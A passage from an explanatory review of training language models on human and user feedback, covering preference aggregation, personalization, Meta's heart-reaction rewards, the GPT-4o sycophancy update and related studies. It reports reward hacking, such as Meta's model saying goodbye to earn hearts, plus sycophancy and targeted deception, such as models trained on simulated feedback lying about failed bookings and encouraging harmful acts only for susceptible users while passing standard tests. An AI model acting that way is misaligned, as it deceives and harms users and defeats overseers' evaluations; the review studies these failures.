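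OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement does not directly measure support for the Model Spec, because participants judged answers and did not review the document. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may come from that training.

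The company turned disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether it would bring the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against people's explanations. The researcher noticed that participants would value a model that recognizes indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read every response with many more participants.

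OpenAI's internal reviewers made the decisions. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular people or groups, and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the wording of the clarification, which covers political content for a broad audience.

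OpenAI says it is cautious because participants judged individual answers, without necessarily considering their wider effects. For example, the risk of writing political messages for individual undecided voters comes from a campaign ordering a million of them. Participants ranking four answers to one prompt have no reason to think about that scale, and a single message may look like a harmless writing task.

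In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority, since OpenAI never agreed to be bound by their choices. OpenAI was less likely to adopt changes that applied at higher levels of its instruction hierarchy, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It introduces the project by saying that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but it made every final decision itself. It did publish the participants' responses, so others can check how it interpreted them.

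### What pooling does to disagreement

OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. A standard reward model cannot set disagreements aside, because it has to give each answer one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) shows that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count.

Suppose a chatbot can answer the father's question about fever medicine in three ways. Answer A gives only the dose, B adds the main warning signs, and C is a full leaflet. Sixty percent of the raters want as little information as possible, so they rank A over B over C. The other 40% think the dose alone isn't enough, and they rank B over C over A.

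Each answer gets one point for every answer a rater ranks below it. A gets two points from 60% of raters and none from the rest, so it averages 1.2. B gets one point from the 60% and two from the 40%, so it averages 1.4, and C averages 0.4. B wins, even though a majority prefers A to both alternatives.

If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards put B 0.31 points above A and A 1.24 points above C. These rewards imply the following choices:

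| Comparison | Raters who chose the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

More data from the same raters would not correct these predictions, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. Reinforcement learning then widens B's small lead. If the starting model gives each answer a third of the time and the penalty weight β is 0.25, the trained model gives B about 77% of the time and A about 23%.

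A developer might deliberately choose B as a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters consider A the worst answer. But B wins only because the options included C, which was nobody's favourite. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have won by 60% to 40%. Whoever decides which answers raters see can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's preferences.

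Majority rule would give A to everyone, including the 40% who think it is the worst answer. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept a majority's decision when they vote on many issues and can expect to win on some of them. Here the same people could lose every time, because those who want more detail about fever medicine probably want more detail about other medicines too.

How much the choice of raters matters depends on how much people's preferences differ. PRISM links its participants' ratings to a survey of their backgrounds and values, and its ranking of language models changed depending on which participants were included. But knowing how groups differ does little to predict what an individual will prefer. In a test by Dong and colleagues, people's profiles did not help GPT-4 predict their choices.

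Ordinary comparisons may also understate how much people differ. If both answers in a pair express the same values, people with very different values may choose the same one for its clarity or length. Community Alignment (2025) first surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found much more variation in their preferences than in the answers of 21 language models. For its dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries, it therefore had models write deliberately varied answers, much as OpenAI did for its survey.

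### Learning each user's preferences

The alternative to pooling is to learn what each user prefers. Gârbacea (2026) advocates this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that a pooled reward suits an "average user" who may not exist. For example, suppose that 60% of people prefer direct answers, 60% prefer short ones and 60% prefer an informal tone, and that these preferences are unrelated. Only about 22% of people then share the majority's preference on all three, so a model that always follows the majority goes against at least one preference of the other 78%.

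One objection to personalized models is that pooled models work well enough, since hundreds of millions of people use them. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never had a personalized model to compare with, and that the average can be high even when the model serves some people badly. Another objection is cost, but she points out that developers can store a small set of extra parameters for each user, and that one existing system serves thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor. She also reports that personalized models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a personalization benchmark.

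She also takes seriously the danger that a model with information about someone's values and weaknesses could manipulate them, or show them only what they already believe. She replies that pooled models influence people too, by pushing everyone towards the majority's norms. That is a fair point, but it does not show that the two dangers are equally serious. A model that makes everyone's essays sound alike does less harm to any one person than a model that has learned to frighten that person into buying something.

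*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to personalize the reward. It starts with an example in which users are split 51% to 49% between two answers. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints every user about half the time. Choosing the answer based on which user is asking could satisfy all of them.

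Their method gives person h the reward

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Each φ is a feature of the answer, such as how much detail it contains, and each w is the weight this person gives that feature. A negative weight means they dislike it. The features are the same for everyone, and a network learns them from many raters' comparisons. Each comparison must be linked to the rater who made it, but the rater's name isn't needed. Raters do not have to explain what they like. For a new user, training keeps the features fixed and finds only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons.

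In the fever example, the raters who prefer A would have a negative weight on detail. The other raters might have a positive weight on warning signs and a small negative weight on length. Training could then give each group the answer it prefers.

Barreto and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the main term is proportional to

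√( (V₁ / n + V₂) / m )

V₁ is how much the error varies between one person's comparisons, and V₂ is how much the average error varies between people. More comparisons from the same raters reduce only V₁'s contribution, while more raters reduce both. If V₁ and V₂ are equal and a developer can afford 1,000 comparisons, this term is about seven times as large with 10 raters making 100 comparisons each as with 1,000 raters making one each. By this measure, collecting most of its early data from about 20 crowdworkers was a poor way for Anthropic to learn about a population.

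The researchers tested the method on 500 simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length or the number of adverbs. After seeing ten of a user's choices, the method predicted new ones correctly about 70% of the time. The older models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the same ten examples. The method adapted well with 30 choices.

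Real users would be harder to predict than the simulated ones, whose preferences never changed and were weighted sums of features, as the method assumes. Real people change their minds, as the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed, so 30 comparisons from one person would contain much more noise. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the simulated users with existing reward models trained on human judgements. After they removed examples on which the reward models mostly agreed, personalization matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But each of those reward models represents the average of many people, so this experiment did not test the method on individuals either.

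### When the answer affects someone else

Personalization assumes that the user's preferences should decide how a model answers, which is hard to defend when the answer affects other people. A father asking about fever medicine for his daughter may prefer a short reply, but she is the one who takes the medicine. Gârbacea accepts this objection and would limit personalization to matters that mainly affect the user, such as tone, format and technical level. The same rules on factual accuracy, safety and harm to third parties would apply to everyone. On topics that involve people's values, she would let a model adapt if users can see and correct what it has learned about them.

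Even with a personalized model, somebody has to decide which matters affect only the user. Gârbacea suggests deciding this through open deliberation whose results people can contest. That would be a collective decision of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI tried to inform.

AI agents that read a user's email and files often affect people other than the user, because many of the messages they write contain information about others. In an example from *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. Claude Opus 4.7's email also includes medical notes identifying who is malnourished. The aid worker is the user, but the households have the most to lose from the disclosure.

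Tamber and colleagues had language models invent 1,350 scenarios like this one, each with two possible messages, and kept only those where at least one message leaked something sensitive according to three AI judges. They then recruited 599 people through Prolific, who made 3,516 annotations. Annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task required. They also chose the better message and explained why. Pairs of annotators agreed about 78% of the time on preferences and on leaks.

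Annotators agreed on omissions 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12 because omissions were uncommon, and annotators who rarely report them will often agree by chance. Annotators also saw only the scenario and the two messages, not the files the agent had read, so they could usually notice an omission only if the other message included the missing detail.

The researchers turned these annotations into a reward in two ways. They trained a reward model on the preferences and the leak labels. They also gave an AI judge the two original messages and everything the annotators had said about them whenever it scored new messages for the same scenario. The judge could then apply an annotator's explanation, such as that the officer did not need medical details, to a message no person had read.

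For each scenario, the model in training writes four messages, and the judge compares every pair on a scale from −2 to +2, in both orders so that position does not affect the result. A message's reward is its average margin over the other three. If it beats one message by 2 and another by 1, and ties with the third, its reward is 1. Training favours messages that score above the group's average. Since an almost empty email leaks nothing, a message loses up to four points if it is less than half the average length of the original messages.

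The table shows results on 200 new scenarios for the small model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, with GPT-5.5 for comparison. The word-matching reward comes from earlier work and checks for listed pieces of information without using human judgements.

| Model and reward | Leaked something | Omitted something | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron before this training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron, word-matching reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
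| Nemotron, trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Nemotron, judge that reads annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

The trained reward model and the judge reduced leaks by about the same amount, but the model trained with the reward model left out more of what the user needed. The researchers had not trained that reward model on omissions because annotators had marked too few of them. The reward therefore included the affected people's interest in privacy directly, but the user's interest in a complete message only through the overall preferences.

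The scores in the table also came from AI judges guided by human annotations. To check such judges, the researchers labelled 60 messages. Giving the judges human annotations of the other message in each pair improved their agreement with the researchers' leak labels, raising average kappa from 0.45 to 0.54, but the annotators' majority verdict agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.62.

None of the annotators was personally affected by the messages they judged. Tamber and colleagues used invented scenarios because collecting and sharing real ones would violate people's privacy. An annotator can say what most people would consider a breach, but a mother in one of those households might want the logistics officer to know that her child is malnourished if that got food to them sooner.

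## Users' own reactions as the signal: Meta AI and GPT-4o

Companies that run chatbots can also get judgements from their users, some of whom click on a thumb or an emoji after reading an answer. Collecting these reactions costs the company almost nothing. Meta and OpenAI have both trained models on them and published accounts of the results. Both companies added the reactions to rewards they already used, which in Meta's case came from hired raters.

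### Predicting a heart

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer and choose a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta turned these hearts into a training reward. They object that hired annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of everyday users.

They chose between hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down by checking which correlated most strongly with people still using Meta AI in their second week. Hearts did, even after controlling for each person's first-day use. This doesn't show that the answers people liked brought them back, because someone who already enjoys the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

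Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The training set contained a million answers, and the researchers raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the reward model had enough of them to learn from. The reward model reads up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the latest prompt and the answer, then estimates the probability of a heart. Training lowers

−s · log P(heart) − (1 − s) · log(1 − P(heart))

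where s is 1 if the answer received a heart and 0 if it did not.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this formula doesn't compare two answers to the same prompt, so a heart may reflect the user's good mood more than the answer. A missing heart is even harder to interpret, because 999 answers in 1,000 don't get one and people must have liked many of those.

To test whether single labels could replace comparisons, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's early helpfulness data and kept only one answer from each pair, marked as preferred or rejected. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers. But a crowdworker had deliberately judged every answer in that dataset, so the test didn't include users who liked an answer and gave no feedback.

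About 85% of the time, the heart model gave a higher score to an answer that had received a heart than to one that had not. The answers in each pair came from different conversations, so some of this accuracy may come from recognizing the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts.

The model predicted very well which versions of Meta AI would attract more hearts. For each of ten versions, the researchers compared the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in how often real users gave hearts, and found a correlation of 0.95. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. Meta could use the score to block a release that would earn fewer hearts. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation does not show that the score remains reliable once a model is trained to raise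 it. Han and colleagues redacted the figures behind the correlation, so outsiders cannot check it.

### Three weightings

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using three reward models. One scored helpfulness and was trained on annotators' comparisons, another scored safety and was trained on data from expert annotators, and the third predicted users' heart reactions. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The Llama model generated four answers to each prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

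All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
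| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase means going from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to 1,280. The reported 95% margins correspond to a gain of 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These margins are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but the same person may send many prompts, so the real margins are wider. The aggressive version's gain is probably real, but the moderate version's could be due to chance.

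Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages don't mean much, because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline. If each version's gap were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

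The helpfulness score that fell also measured the annotators' idea of helpfulness. Since the researchers began by doubting that annotators represent users, a lower score could in principle mean that the model was getting closer to what users want. The trial didn't ask users which version had helped them more. But what the models did to earn hearts makes the generous interpretation hard to believe.

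### Ending the conversation to get a heart

People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. One user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time.

Han and colleagues count this repetition as reward hacking in the aggressive version. They report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, which didn't repeat itself this way but said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

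Losing those questions could matter more than the extra goodbyes. When a father asks about fever medicine, a good chatbot may need to ask how much his daughter weighs. He is unlikely to react to that question with a heart, though he might react that way to the answer that follows. Training that rewards each message separately does little to encourage such questions.

The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

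It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. Both versions trained on hearts had slightly more safety violations than the baseline.

For future versions, Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer is already helpful enough, instead of adding the rewards. This resembles SearchLLM's formula, in which a rich answer gets little reward if it fails a basic requirement. The change would keep the model from saying "bye" to someone who still needs help, provided the helpfulness model detects that need.

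The trial is unusually direct evidence because real users supplied the reward and other real users tested the result. But it covers only one company's chatbot, and the signal comes from the few people who react.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in the same year. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

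By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used feedback, memory (information kept from a user's earlier conversations) and more recent data. Each change had seemed to help when tested separately.

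OpenAI's two explanations differ slightly on whether its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was new. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists this feedback among the signals OpenAI already used to teach models to apply its principles. The later one describes it as an "additional reward signal" in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in a different way, but the company hasn't explained the difference or published how much weight it gave the feedback.

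### How much OpenAI blames the thumbs

In its first explanation, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This makes user feedback sound like the main cause.

The second explanation is more cautious. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes may have combined to cause the problem. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it "likely" amplified the shift. Memory also sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

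OpenAI therefore treats the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a contributing cause, but doesn't say how much of the failure it explains. Training the same update again without that reward would help answer this, but OpenAI has not published such a test.

A modest change in weights could have a large effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer three points above the honest one. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.6 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3). At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time, the share of flattering answers rises from less than 1% to about 88%, even though users' taste is the same in both cases.

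### Why testing did not stop it

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. The results of the company's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company chose to rely on their reactions despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

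These user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use ChatGPT. A model that has learned to attract thumbs-up will tend to do well on the ratings, whether or not it has become more useful. Ziegler and colleagues' warning about testing a model on the workforce that trained it also applies to users.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its quantitative results are good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model early. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly and said it would describe even small changes in future.

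OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on users' reactions. Meta's experience suggests this sensible aim will be hard to achieve. Han and colleagues found that long-term outcomes, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, are much harder to predict from its answers than heart reactions are. OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several default personalities and to explore ways for the public to influence ChatGPT's default behaviour. It published its public survey on the Model Spec four months later.

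### Hired raters reward agreement too

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. By that definition, any human rater can teach it to a model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews earlier research that found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, and found that people's recorded preferences tended to favour answers that matched the user's views. Going back to hired raters would therefore not remove the problem.

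*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also summarizes a mathematical account of how training strengthens this tendency. Let s be 1 when an answer endorses what the user believes and 0 when it does not. As the reward begins to influence the model, the share of endorsing answers moves in the direction of the covariance between s and the reward, measured on the starting model's answers. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. For a yes-or-no property such as s, it equals

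a · (1 − a) · (average reward if endorsing − average reward if not)

where a is the share of endorsing answers at the start. So the first push is towards agreement whenever agreeing answers earn more on average, even if raters prefer plenty of individual answers that disagree.

Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time, and every endorsing answer scores half a point higher than every other answer. Under the exact solution, that rate rises to 29% when β is 1 and 65% when β is 0.25.

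This explains how amplification could happen, but evidence about deployed models is less clear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of this evidence is observational and often can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. The GPT-4o case has the same weakness because OpenAI changed several things at once.

### When the model knows who will judge

The risk that a model learns to tell raters what they want to hear is greater with users than with most hired raters. A user who judges an answer also wrote the prompt, which may contain clues about what that user wants to hear. The model has no such clues about a contractor who is judging answers to a stranger's prompt.

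About five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to test what a model could learn from such feedback. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only individual answers labelled good or bad rather than pairs of answers to compare.

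Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation. In one, users told a chatbot therapist they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed and the user, who couldn't see the error, tended to react badly if the chatbot mentioned it. The other two involved advice about a risky decision and questions about politics.

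The model had started with safety training and behaved well in most cases. After a few rounds, it encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

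So few users are enough because the exact solution for the trained model depends on the reward for each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals that the user will approve of bad advice, the other 98% of users' good ratings for good advice don't prevent the model from learning to give bad advice to that user. A contractor's ratings don't create this problem unless the contractor is also the one chatting, as Anthropic's crowdworkers were.

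Two safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model began talking people out of travelling instead, for example asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

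Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed them to reward harmful answers. Their experiments show what training can do if some users react this way, but not how many real users do.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might weaken people's control over their own beliefs, values or actions. When users rated these conversations, the share of thumbs-up was higher than in conversations overall. The disempowerment potential may not be the reason, since the flagged conversations may have been more personal, and people may rate a chatbot more generously when it has listened to their troubles. Either way, a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to favour similar answers.

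### Meta's later use of reactions

Meta has since treated reactions more cautiously in another product. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether a person continued the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

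Their reasons fit what had happened with hearts. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Reaction rates differed so much between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognizing the type. It could also give too much weight to how happy the user had seemed before the answer.

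Meta kept two of the signals, continuing the conversation and thumbs-up, as extra scores for choosing which sampled answers to use in supervised fine-tuning. Judgements from trained annotators remained the main reward. Users still influenced the model through live trials, in which Meta compared how often and how much people chatted with each version. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did better than the one before.

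The exception, version 12, shows that a reward based mainly on annotators can fail in a similar way. A reward model trained on conversations from real users scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live trial, people chatted 2.9% less, a drop that the scores from the first reward model had not predicted. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting its reward.

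Live trials also have a limit. Meta was trying to increase engagement, but people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off.

### Filtering out careless users

Users also click carelessly, and a company can't easily tell when they do. It can test paid raters' consistency by giving them the same item twice, but it can't make users rate an item again. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to identify careless users from their ordinary choices between two answers, which ChatGPT sometimes asks people to make.

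Normally, both answers come from the same model. Cai and Li would take one from a stronger model, A, and the other from a weaker model, B. An attentive user should choose A more often than B, while someone who clicks at random will choose each about half the time. They write this as

P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a user with an η of 0.5 chooses A 62% of the time.

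The calculation needs a separate value for μ, because it can't be determined from the users' choices alone. A user who chooses A 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest asking engineers or language experts to judge a few dozen pairs, which makes third-party judgments the standard for assessing the users.

An algorithm called expectation–maximization then estimates how attentiveness varies across users. It estimates each person's attentiveness from their choices, uses the results to update the estimated distribution for the whole group, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The company can keep only users who are very likely to be above a chosen level of attentiveness. In the main experiments, Cai and Li kept the top 80%.

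The experiment used 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. A reward model made the choice when the user was attentive, and otherwise the choice was random. A Qwen model was then trained on these choices with DPO. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the original for one set of prompts and one mix of users.

| Models that wrote the two answers | μ | All users | After filtering | Filtering with true attentiveness known |
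|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the models differed in strength and did nothing when they were the same, as the formula predicts. With the first pair of models, the improvement ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points across two sets of prompts and two mixes of users. A large gap between models makes careless users easier to spot, but Cai and Li caution that very weak answers are less useful for DPO training. A real company would also be giving its users worse answers to test them.

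Fifty choices per person is a lot to expect, since few participants in Prolific's study made even five. With μ at 0.74, an attentive user would choose A about 37 times out of 50, give or take 3, and a random clicker about 25 times, so the two are fairly easy to tell apart. With ten choices, the expected numbers are about 7 and 5, and chance often reverses their order.

Like the filters for paid raters, this one can misclassify users with unusual tastes as careless. If the weaker model writes shorter answers, a careful reader who prefers short answers will often choose B, and the formula can only treat this as inattention because η can't be negative. The simulation could not reveal this problem because it used the same reward model to represent every attentive user.

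Attentiveness does not protect against sycophancy either, because some people who read both answers closely will still prefer the one that flatters them. If the stronger model is also the more flattering one, the filter will keep these people and may remove users who object to the flattery.

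## Users' written corrections and the judges that score them

A user's next message often explains what was good or bad about an answer, which a heart or a thumbs-down does not. One ChatGPT user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then replied, "i said 2000 + word". Researchers disagree about whether messages like this are a better training signal than third-party ratings, and part of the disagreement is about the AI judges that score the results.

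### Two ways to learn from what users write

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Meta, argue for learning from users. They worked with WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT. GPT-4o classed 26.5% of the users' messages as new attempts at the same task with feedback included. Only 1.25% were praise, since satisfied users often leave without commenting.

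This sorting involves some guesswork. One user asked about the cultural significance of wearing a hood in an invented world, then asked how that world's social classes viewed the custom. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback because it shows what the first answer could have covered, but the user may have become curious about something else.

Their first method uses these messages to rewrite answers. Llama 3.1 8B reads its earlier answer and the user's reply, then writes a new version. The researchers train the model on the pair with DPO, treating the new version as preferred and the original as rejected. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write its own answers. Llama therefore corrected these answers using complaints that users had written about ChatGPT's.

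The second method also works when the user never replied. A language model extracts up to five preferences, such as a liking for statistics, from the user's past messages. Llama generates 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the list of preferences, and the best and worst answers form a pair for DPO. The rater is still a third party rather than the user, though it has some information about the user.

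### How much the users' messages added

For testing, the researchers held back the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model summarized each user's preferences from earlier conversations, then chose between the trained model's answer and ChatGPT's original one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version of Llama won.

| Training | Fit with the user's preferences | Following instructions | Overall |
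|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Answers rewritten without the user's reply | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Reward model that knows nothing about the user | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Answers rewritten using the user's reply | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward model that sees the user's preferences | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Rewriting with the user's reply raised the overall score by 19.5 percentage points, compared with 13.8 points for rewriting without it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test that doesn't involve particular users, the reply made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%, after correcting for length). Both reward models did far better on that test, at about 77% to 78%.

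The gains from rewriting also depended heavily on a third-party judge deciding which corrections to keep. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, along with other pairs that seemed low in quality. Training on users' replies gained 23.4 points on the WildChat test with these filters, but only 2.5 without them.

Ten recruited participants each judged 50 answers and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time. This supports the claim that training helped, but the participants did not compare either model with one trained without information from users.

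In a further experiment, simulated users pointed out the first wrong step in 10,000 faulty math solutions. Training on the corrected solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. These benchmarks have right answers, so the gain doesn't depend on a judge's subjective scores. But the simulated users knew where the mistakes were because human annotators had already marked them, so the signal came from third parties even though it was written as a user's message.

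### Better on short questions, worse on hard ones

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They studied conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, which was collected from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini labelled every message after the first in each conversation as praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or neither. The four kinds were rephrased requests, requests for clarification, reports of an error with a correction, and reports of an error without one.

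On about 100 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Even correctly identified feedback can be misleading. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users had praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the requests behind them, either from the request alone or from the request, the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on the new answers with supervised fine-tuning.

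GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. In each pair of scores below, the first is for a model trained on answers written without the complaint, and the second is for a model trained on answers written with it.

| Source of complaints and model trained | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53, 6.68 | 28.7, 24.5 |
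| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87, 5.86 | 49.0, 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38, 6.86 | 28.0, 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77, 6.32 | 51.7, 31.8 |

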